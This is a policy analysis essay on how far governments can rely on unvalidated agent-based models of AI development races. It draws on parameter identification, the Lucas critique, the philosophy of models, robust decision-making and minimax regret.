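Economists have long complained that agent-based models have too many adjustable parameters. A modeller who drops the assumption that people are perfectly rational must choose among countless ways they could fall short of it, which the economist Christopher Sims called the "wilderness of bounded rationality". A modeller with enough freedom can match almost any pattern in past data. Several settings may match it equally well but lead to different predictions about what a new policy would do.

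One remedy is to estimate the parameters by simulation. The modeller picks some statistics, such as the average growth of house prices and how much it varies, then runs the model with different parameter values until the simulated statistics are as close as possible to the real ones. Trying every combination of ten values per parameter takes 1,000 runs for three parameters and ten billion for ten parameters, so modellers use search methods that try only the most promising combinations. The Bank of Italy has published software for this, which it first developed for its housing model.

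Poledna and colleagues instead took most of their parameters, such as tax rates and the number of firms in each industry, directly from official statistics, so they had little to adjust.

Race models have few parameters, and the race experiment showed that they can fail to fit data. But even two unknown parameters are enough to cause this problem, as a calculation done for this report shows. Suppose a regulator observes that developers in a standard short race are unsafe 88% of the time. Each row of the table is a version of the basic race model that reproduces this figure exactly. The last two columns show the model's recommendation and its prediction if the regulator fines unsafe developers 10 points per round.

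| Disaster probability | Selection intensity (β) | Unsafe share now | Advice | Unsafe share with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000266 | 88% | Do not regulate | 85% |
| 60% | 0.001 | 88% | Regulate | 74% |
| 70% | 0.00224 | 88% | Regulate | 45% |

A low disaster probability makes unsafe development very profitable, but a low β means developers hardly respond to profits, so the two can cancel out. All three rows fit perfectly, so the regulator can't tell which is right by using another search method or a longer record of the same share. It would need a different kind of observation, such as how developers respond to a small trial fine. If the fine cut the unsafe share to 74%, the second row would be the right one.

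Still, the race model is small enough that a modeller can find every combination of β and disaster probability that fits and show the regulator all of them, which would be impossible with the Austrian model. A race paper that reports only its best-fitting values gives up this advantage.

### Why a good forecast may not help with a new policy

The trial fine identifies the right row only if it changes what companies earn and nothing else about how they decide. Modellers should not take this for granted. In what is now known as the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect, so a past pattern may no longer hold when the policy changes.

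The best-known example concerns inflation. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the benefit for employment fades. The earlier pattern was therefore real but a poor guide to policies that tried to exploit it, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

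The Austrian model is open to the same objection. Its agents keep updating their forecasts of growth and inflation, which partly answers Lucas. But in the version for late 2010, households spend a fixed 94% of their income on consumption. If the government announced a higher sales tax from January, many real households would buy cars and furniture in December, but the simulated ones would not.

Forecasting contests guard against models that have merely been adjusted to fit the past, but they don't address Lucas's critique. The simplest method in the Austrian contest forecast GDP as well as the agent-based model did, even though it contains no taxes, households or government. Its accuracy doesn't show that it could predict the effect of a tax, so equal accuracy doesn't show that the agent-based model could either. The Nasdaq predictions were vague, but they are better evidence on this point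 because they concerned a change in the rules. They also included changes in dealers' strategies, which a simulation with fixed strategies would have missed.

Equilibrium models became the standard response to Lucas. They derive behaviour from people's preferences and the limits they face, which a new policy is less likely to change than habits. This requires strong assumptions about how well people understand the economy.

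The critique applies only partly to race models, because their companies switch strategies when a fine changes what they earn. But companies that imitate others respond only after earnings have changed, while a real company would start preparing when the government announced the fine. More importantly, companies in the models can't invent a new strategy to get around the rule.

Another original calculation extends the worked example with a 60% disaster risk, in which a fine of 35 points per round is enough to make imitators safe. Suppose companies can also pay 5 points per round to hide unsafe work from the regulator completely. A company that does so earns 55 points against a safe rival, compared with 50 for being safe, and 25 points against a rival that also hides unsafe work, compared with 0 for being safe. Nearly all companies would then develop unsafely in secret while appearing to the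 regulator to comply.

Researchers could test for this problem with the race game that volunteers have already played. They would fit the model to a first set of races, publish a prediction for races with a fine, and then have new participants play those races, with the option of paying to hide unsafe moves. If the prediction failed even in this simple game, a government would have good reason not to rely on the model's estimate of how a fine would affect real companies.

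## What may a government do with a model it cannot validate?

A government that has to decide on an AI rule next year can't wait for someone to validate a race model. If it ignored the models, it would fall back on a vaguer picture of how companies compete. It could instead use them for something less demanding than forecasting. Which uses are reasonable depends partly on an older dispute among philosophers and economists about what anyone can learn from a model that describes nothing real.

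### Learning from imaginary worlds

*Credible Worlds* (Sugden 2000) defends two famous economic models that nobody could test directly. In George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But at any price p, owners will sell only if their cars are worth less than p to them. The cars on offer are then worth p/2 to their owners on average and 3p/4 to buyers. Buyers won't pay p for them, so no cars are sold. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two kinds of coin lie on a board, and a coin moves if the share of its neighbours that are of its own kind is below some threshold. Even if the threshold is only a third, the board usually ends up sharply segregated.

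Sugden thinks we learn from these models much as we learn about one city from another. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia will expect it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. Sugden treats Schelling's board as another, imaginary city. It supports the same kind of inference if it is credible, meaning that it could be real given what we know about the world. The assumptions of a credible model fit together, like the actions of a character in a good novel, and agree with what we know about causes, such as the fact that many people mind being heavily outnumbered.

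A credible explanation can still be false. Lenders who refused mortgages to black families may have done more to segregate a real city than residents' preferences about their neighbors did, and Schelling's model would look just as convincing. Sugden urges great caution in drawing conclusions about the real world from any model.

The basic race model does worse on Sugden's test than Schelling's board. Its companies copy whoever earns more, although experiments have found little evidence that people behave this way. A company that finishes slightly late also gets nothing. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model are easier to imagine, because a small lead earns them only slightly more.

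### Proofs of possibility

Grüne-Yanoff (2013) argues in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* that a model doesn't have to be credible for us to learn from it. It only has to give us a good reason to become more or less confident in some belief about the world. A model can do this without resembling anything real if the belief is that something is necessary or impossible. For example, many people used to think that only racist preferences could produce sharp segregation. Schelling's coin model showed that milder preferences could be enough. That result might lead a city government to change its policy even if nobody knows what caused segregation there.

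A model can also be informative when it fails to reproduce what happened. Researchers simulated a Native American settlement in the American Southwest, using data on its soil and weather, and tried many rules for when a household would leave. None of the rules reproduced the settlement's complete abandonment. Grüne-Yanoff takes this as a reason to think that the environment alone did not drive people out.

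He concedes that we learn nothing from a model that proves something is possible if everyone already believes it. That is a problem for the main result of the race models. Few people in the industry need to learn that competition can push companies into risks they would all rather avoid, since 1,386 employees have signed a statement about that pressure. Bova and colleagues' model of auditors is more informative, because an official might assume that paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch must make companies safer. The official can learn from the model that such a scheme can fail, and so has a reason to ask what would keep good auditors in business.

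In *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015), Fumagalli argues that we can learn about real things from models of this kind only if we add information or assumptions about those things. He criticises the models' defenders for not explaining which features of a model let us learn from it. On this view, we can learn about cities from coins on a board only because we also know something about the people who live in cities.

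Grüne-Yanoff could accept much of this, because he says we learn from a model in combination with what we already know. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much of the learning comes from the model and how much from the added information. Either way, a government needs that information, such as what companies know about their auditors.

Other philosophers want modellers to do more than show what is possible. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, which concerns simulations of scientific research, argues that testing a model's robustness could make it more valuable, but that presenting it as a mere proof of possibility doesn't. In *Not-so-minimal Models*, Casini uses two simulations of asset prices to argue that even a very unrealistic model can explain real events, provided its results also hold outside the model. Race modellers have made some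 progress on robustness but very little on showing that their results hold outside the models.

### Truces in the trenches

The prisoner's dilemma, which describes much of the basic race model's dilemma zone, has a poor record of explaining real events. In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) found almost 16,000 articles about the game since 1960, but very few that apply it in detail to events outside a laboratory. They therefore examined the best-known attempt, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

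In the First World War, soldiers in opposing trenches often arranged informal truces, despite constant pressure from commanders to fight. Axelrod explained this as cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He argued that both sides were playing Tit-for-Tat, cooperating first and then copying the other side, as Conditionally Safe companies do. Much of the history fits his explanation, since soldiers retaliated when the enemy broke a truce and shot up harmless targets such as barns to show what they could do. The truces broke down when headquarters began to order frequent raids, which soldiers could not fake.

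Other facts don't fit the game. Two sides playing Tit-for-Tat should never break a truce, but breaches were common, and the retaliation was typically three times as strong as the breach. Truces lasted partly because soldiers came to feel morally bound by them, which the game doesn't model. Above all, the game can't explain why some stretches of the front were quiet and others were not. Ashworth, the historian whose research Axelrod relied on, estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. He found them overwhelmingly between ordinary units, since elite units had different attitudes and incentives.

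Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that the game did not even help researchers look in the right place. The soldiers understood reciprocity without it. One soldier wrote a story in which British troops, ordered to raid the German trench, offer the Germans money and a stray dog for a volunteer prisoner. The Germans refuse, but offer a dead comrade's body if the British call off the raid.

One case, however well chosen, cannot settle the value of a game. Northcott and Alexandrova acknowledge that the prisoner's dilemma has sometimes prompted useful research, for instance on how entrepreneurs deal with investors. The detailed history they propose instead is also easier to write after the event, when letters and interviews exist.

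But a government could start collecting that material now. Ashworth's explanation depended on differences between kinds of unit. In an AI company, the corresponding difference may be between the people who test a model and those who have to sell it. A regulator could interview both groups about why OpenAI shortened its testing in 2025, and might learn whether the company was reacting to a rival, to its investors or to its own view of the risk. The basic race model treats each company as a single player, so it can't represent a disagreement inside one.

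### One step in a longer argument

In *Argumentative Landscapes*, Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski (2020) propose judging a model by the argument it is used in. They study models of how a scientific community explores possible lines of research, and observe that philosophers who build such models often draw stronger conclusions than their premises support. They also recommend judging related models together, as a family. Aydinonat has since applied the idea to economics in *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*.

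The table does this for an argument that a government might make for a compulsory waiting period before companies use new models.

| Step in the argument | What could support it |
|---|---|
| Skipping safety tests saves a company time | The company's project records |
| Finishing first is worth much more than finishing second | Profits of leading and second-placed companies |
| Companies therefore skip more tests than is good for them jointly | A race model |
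| A waiting period would lead them to do more testing | Trials and inspections |
| The extra safety is worth the delay | A judgement about risks, benefits and who bears them |

The model supports only the third step of the argument. Someone who rejects the fourth step can accept the model, so a more elaborate version of it would not change their mind.

Setting out an argument in this way doesn't make its premises true. It also helps only while people keep the premises and conclusion together, and in politics people often repeat the conclusion alone. The team behind the basic race model dropped an important condition when it restated its results as a rule about sprints and marathons. There is little guidance yet on how to keep track of such omissions. *Economic Models in the Wild* (2026), a study of how people use models in policy debates, notes that there does not seem to be a framework for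 analysing the different arguments in which models appear.

### When an illustration becomes a forecast

Researchers in social simulation distinguish seven purposes a model can serve, each of which needs a different justification. Using a model for a new purpose requires a new justification, and often a new model.

| Purpose | What it requires | Race models so far |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Repeated success with data the modeller did not know | No success |
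| Explanation | A plausible mechanism that reproduces observed patterns | Weak evidence |
| Description | A documented link to a particular case | No case |
| Theoretical exposition | Thorough exploration of how the model behaves | Well developed |
| Illustration | A clear example of an idea | The payoff matrix |
| Analogy | A fruitful way of thinking, with no claim to evidence | Common in public debate |
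| Social learning | A model that the people concerned build or revise together | No known attempt |

*The Limits to Growth* is a famous example of an illustration that people mistook for a forecast. Researchers published it in 1972 for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists and business leaders. Their simulation showed how delayed reactions between population, industry and natural resources could end in collapse. They wrote that its graphs were not exact predictions, but many readers attacked them as forecasts. The researchers were partly responsible for this, because they often wrote about the simulation's variables as if they were the real world's population and resources, and they thought the model was already of some use to decision-makers.

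Han and colleagues took a similar risk when they presented a thorough theoretical exposition as directly useful to policymakers. The word "predict" adds to the confusion, because a minister may well think that modellers who use it have correctly forecast real events before.

The last purpose in the table may be the most promising for a model without data. In a national park in the Cévennes, in southern France, farmers took part in a role-playing game about pine trees spreading over their pastures. They then wanted to use the simulation behind the game to plan real work. The modellers had not built it for planning, so they first made a new version with a more detailed map.

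A regulator could ask company staff, auditors and outside researchers to set the numbers in a race model and argue about its rules. They might discover, for instance, that they agree about the speed advantage and disagree only about harm to outsiders. The exercise wouldn't produce a forecast. The main danger is that the companies would dominate it, since they have most of the information.

### Planning without a forecast

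People who plan water supplies have to build for a climate that nobody can forecast in detail. They call uncertainty "deep" when those involved don't know, or can't agree on, which model is right, how likely its inputs are, or how to value its results. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making for such cases in the early 2000s. The analyst simulates a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and looks for what the futures where it fails have in common. The planners then revise the plan and test it again.

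A water agency in southern California learned in this way that its plan was vulnerable if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. The agency could watch for these developments and prepare extra measures in case they occurred.

Using a model to look for weaknesses in a rule demands less of the model than forecasting does, but it only finds weaknesses that the model can represent. Analysts who tested an AI rule on the basic race model would learn that it lowers developers' earnings when disasters are unlikely, but not that developers might evade it, because developers in that model cannot hide unsafe work. The analysts would therefore have to test the rule on several models, including some in which developers can evade it.

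In a 2020 *Nature* manifesto on models in policy, Saltelli and colleagues ask modellers to test their assumptions, to avoid more complexity than the data can support, and to admit that the choice of a model reflects interests and values. They also warn against precise numbers that conceal ignorance, and want experts to say when they have no answer. The basic race model is admirably simple, but it does poorly on values because it counts only developers' earnings as social welfare. That is a value judgement, and it can determine which zone a race is in.

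The British government has had formal guidance on analysis since 2015, when the Treasury published the *Aqua Book* after an expensive mistake. In 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled the award of a major rail franchise, partly because officials had used a tool built for another purpose to calculate how much financial backing the bidders needed. The tool left out inflation, which the bids included. The *Aqua Book* gives separate people responsibility for commissioning an analysis, carrying it out and checking it. It calls for more checking when more is at stake, and for analysts to explain to decision-makers how uncertain the results are.

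A minister may still look at an unvalidated model, but someone has to write down the question it will be used to answer, and someone else has to confirm that it is fit for that question. The basic race model would probably be fit for showing whether companies could all end up taking risks that none of them wants, but it would not be fit for estimating how much a particular fine would reduce those risks.

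### Which mistake would be worse?

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing without agreed probabilities. The regret of an option is the difference between its result and the result of the best option available. A government that follows the rule works out the largest regret each option could bring and picks the option with the smallest.

An original calculation applies the rule to the standard short race, with a speed advantage of 1.5. It assumes that enforcement is complete and costs nothing, and all amounts are in units of what a safe developer earns. With enforcement, every developer is safe and earns 1. Without it, copying makes developers safe only if the disaster probability, p_r, is above 78%. Otherwise they are unsafe and earn 1.5 × (1 − p_r) on average.

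Enforcement has its largest regret, 0.5, if disasters never happen, because unsafe developers would have earned 1.5. Leaving the race alone has its largest regret, 0.67, if the disaster probability is just under 78%, because unsafe developers then earn only 0.33. If each disaster also does harm of 10 to outsiders, the added expected loss of 7.8 raises that regret to 8.4. Minimax regret favours enforcement with or without the harm to outsiders.

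| Harm to outsiders | Worst regret with enforcement | Worst regret without it | Enforcement is still preferable if it costs less than | Free enforcement is preferable if the disaster probability could exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 78 | 39 | 1.0% |

A higher enforcement cost increases the loss from an unneeded rule and reduces the loss from not having a needed one. If nobody outside the race can be harmed, the case for enforcement fails once inspections and delays cost more than 8% of a safe developer's earnings, or when the speed advantage is above 1.67, even if enforcement is free. With harm of 10 to outsiders, enforcement could cost almost four times what a safe developer earns and still be preferable. But if companies can hide their unsafe work completely, the whole cost of enforcement is wasted.

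The last column of the table shows the main weakness of minimax regret, which is that its recommendation depends on the worst case somebody is willing to consider. Suppose harm to outsiders is 10 and everyone agrees that the disaster probability is at most 5%. The worst regret of leaving the race alone is then only 0.08, so the rule favours leaving it alone. Yet a government that knew the probability was exactly 5% would do slightly better by enforcing. People who want a particular answer can often get it by arguing for a higher or lower maximum probability.

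The result for a harm of 10 depends little on the disputed parts of the race model. If the loser got half the prize, copying would lead developers to act safely at disaster probabilities above 33% instead of 78%. Leaving the race alone could still bring a regret of 3.3, far more than 0.5. The result depends mainly on the harm to outsiders and the highest disaster probability worth considering, neither of which comes from the model.

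The result can also change when a government has more than two options. The economist Charles Manski has proposed that governments facing this kind of uncertainty should diversify, as investors do. Suppose there are many similar races and no harm to outsiders, and that companies in the unregulated races stay unsafe whatever happens in the others. Enforcing safety in 57% of the races then reduces the worst regret to 0.29, compared with 0.5 for enforcing it in all of them. The government could also compare the regulated and unregulated races to learn what the rule does. If the harm to outsiders is 10, however, the best share is 94% and the worst regret is still 0.47, so diversifying gains almost nothing. Diversifying is also impossible when there is only a single race to build the first AI that surpasses people at everything.

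### Who has to prove what?

Minimax regret treats the two mistakes alike, but in politics whoever proposes a new rule usually has to show that it is necessary. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, stated its position in the title of an article, *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. Many researchers who are not opposed to regulation also want more evidence. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other computer scientists and policy scholars called for AI policy to be based on science and evidence.

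Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is essential, but warn that setting too high a standard for it leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also hold much of the relevant information. If a government refuses to act without proof, a company has less reason to collect or publish anything that might provide it.

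They therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence. Their 15 goals for regulation include registering advanced AI models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. A government can justify such rules without believing any race model, because the rules are useful even if there is no race.

The opposite worry is that people will mistake a model for evidence. In *Pay no attention to the model behind the curtain* (2023), the statistician Philip Stark accepts that some phenomena have reliable, tested models, but writes that many other models have little or no scientific connection to what they are supposed to explain. Once a model has produced a number, people tend to take the number seriously without asking where it came from.

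Either side of the debate over AI rules could cite an untested race model as authority. Someone who wants strict rules can quote the result that almost 100% of developers end up unsafe, while someone who wants no rules can quote the advice to promote unsafe behaviour in long races. Both come from the same model and depend on numbers that nobody has measured.

Economic policymakers treat a model's result as a reference point and adjust it by judgement, according to preliminary findings described by Rebuilding Macroeconomics, a British research network. This limits the danger, but policymakers also use models to make their decisions look legitimate, and a reference point can mislead if nobody has a good reason to start from it. An official who has heard that companies become safe at a disaster probability of 78% may keep thinking in terms of that figure, although it depends on the assumption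 that the winner takes everything. It would be safer to leave out the figure and tell the official which assumptions raise or lower the threshold.

An untested model is too weak to justify either an expensive rule that would be hard to repeal or a promise not to regulate. A duty to report testing times and accidents needs much less support, because it costs little and a government can easily end it. It would still burden companies, especially small ones, and collecting evidence can become an excuse for delay.

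A legislature could guard against such delay by setting a deadline and deciding in advance what would count as evidence. For example, it could require companies to report their testing times for two years, with a waiting period to take effect if they test for much less time after a rival's release. Companies might run longer tests during those two years to avoid the waiting period, so the reporting requirement would have to continue afterwards.
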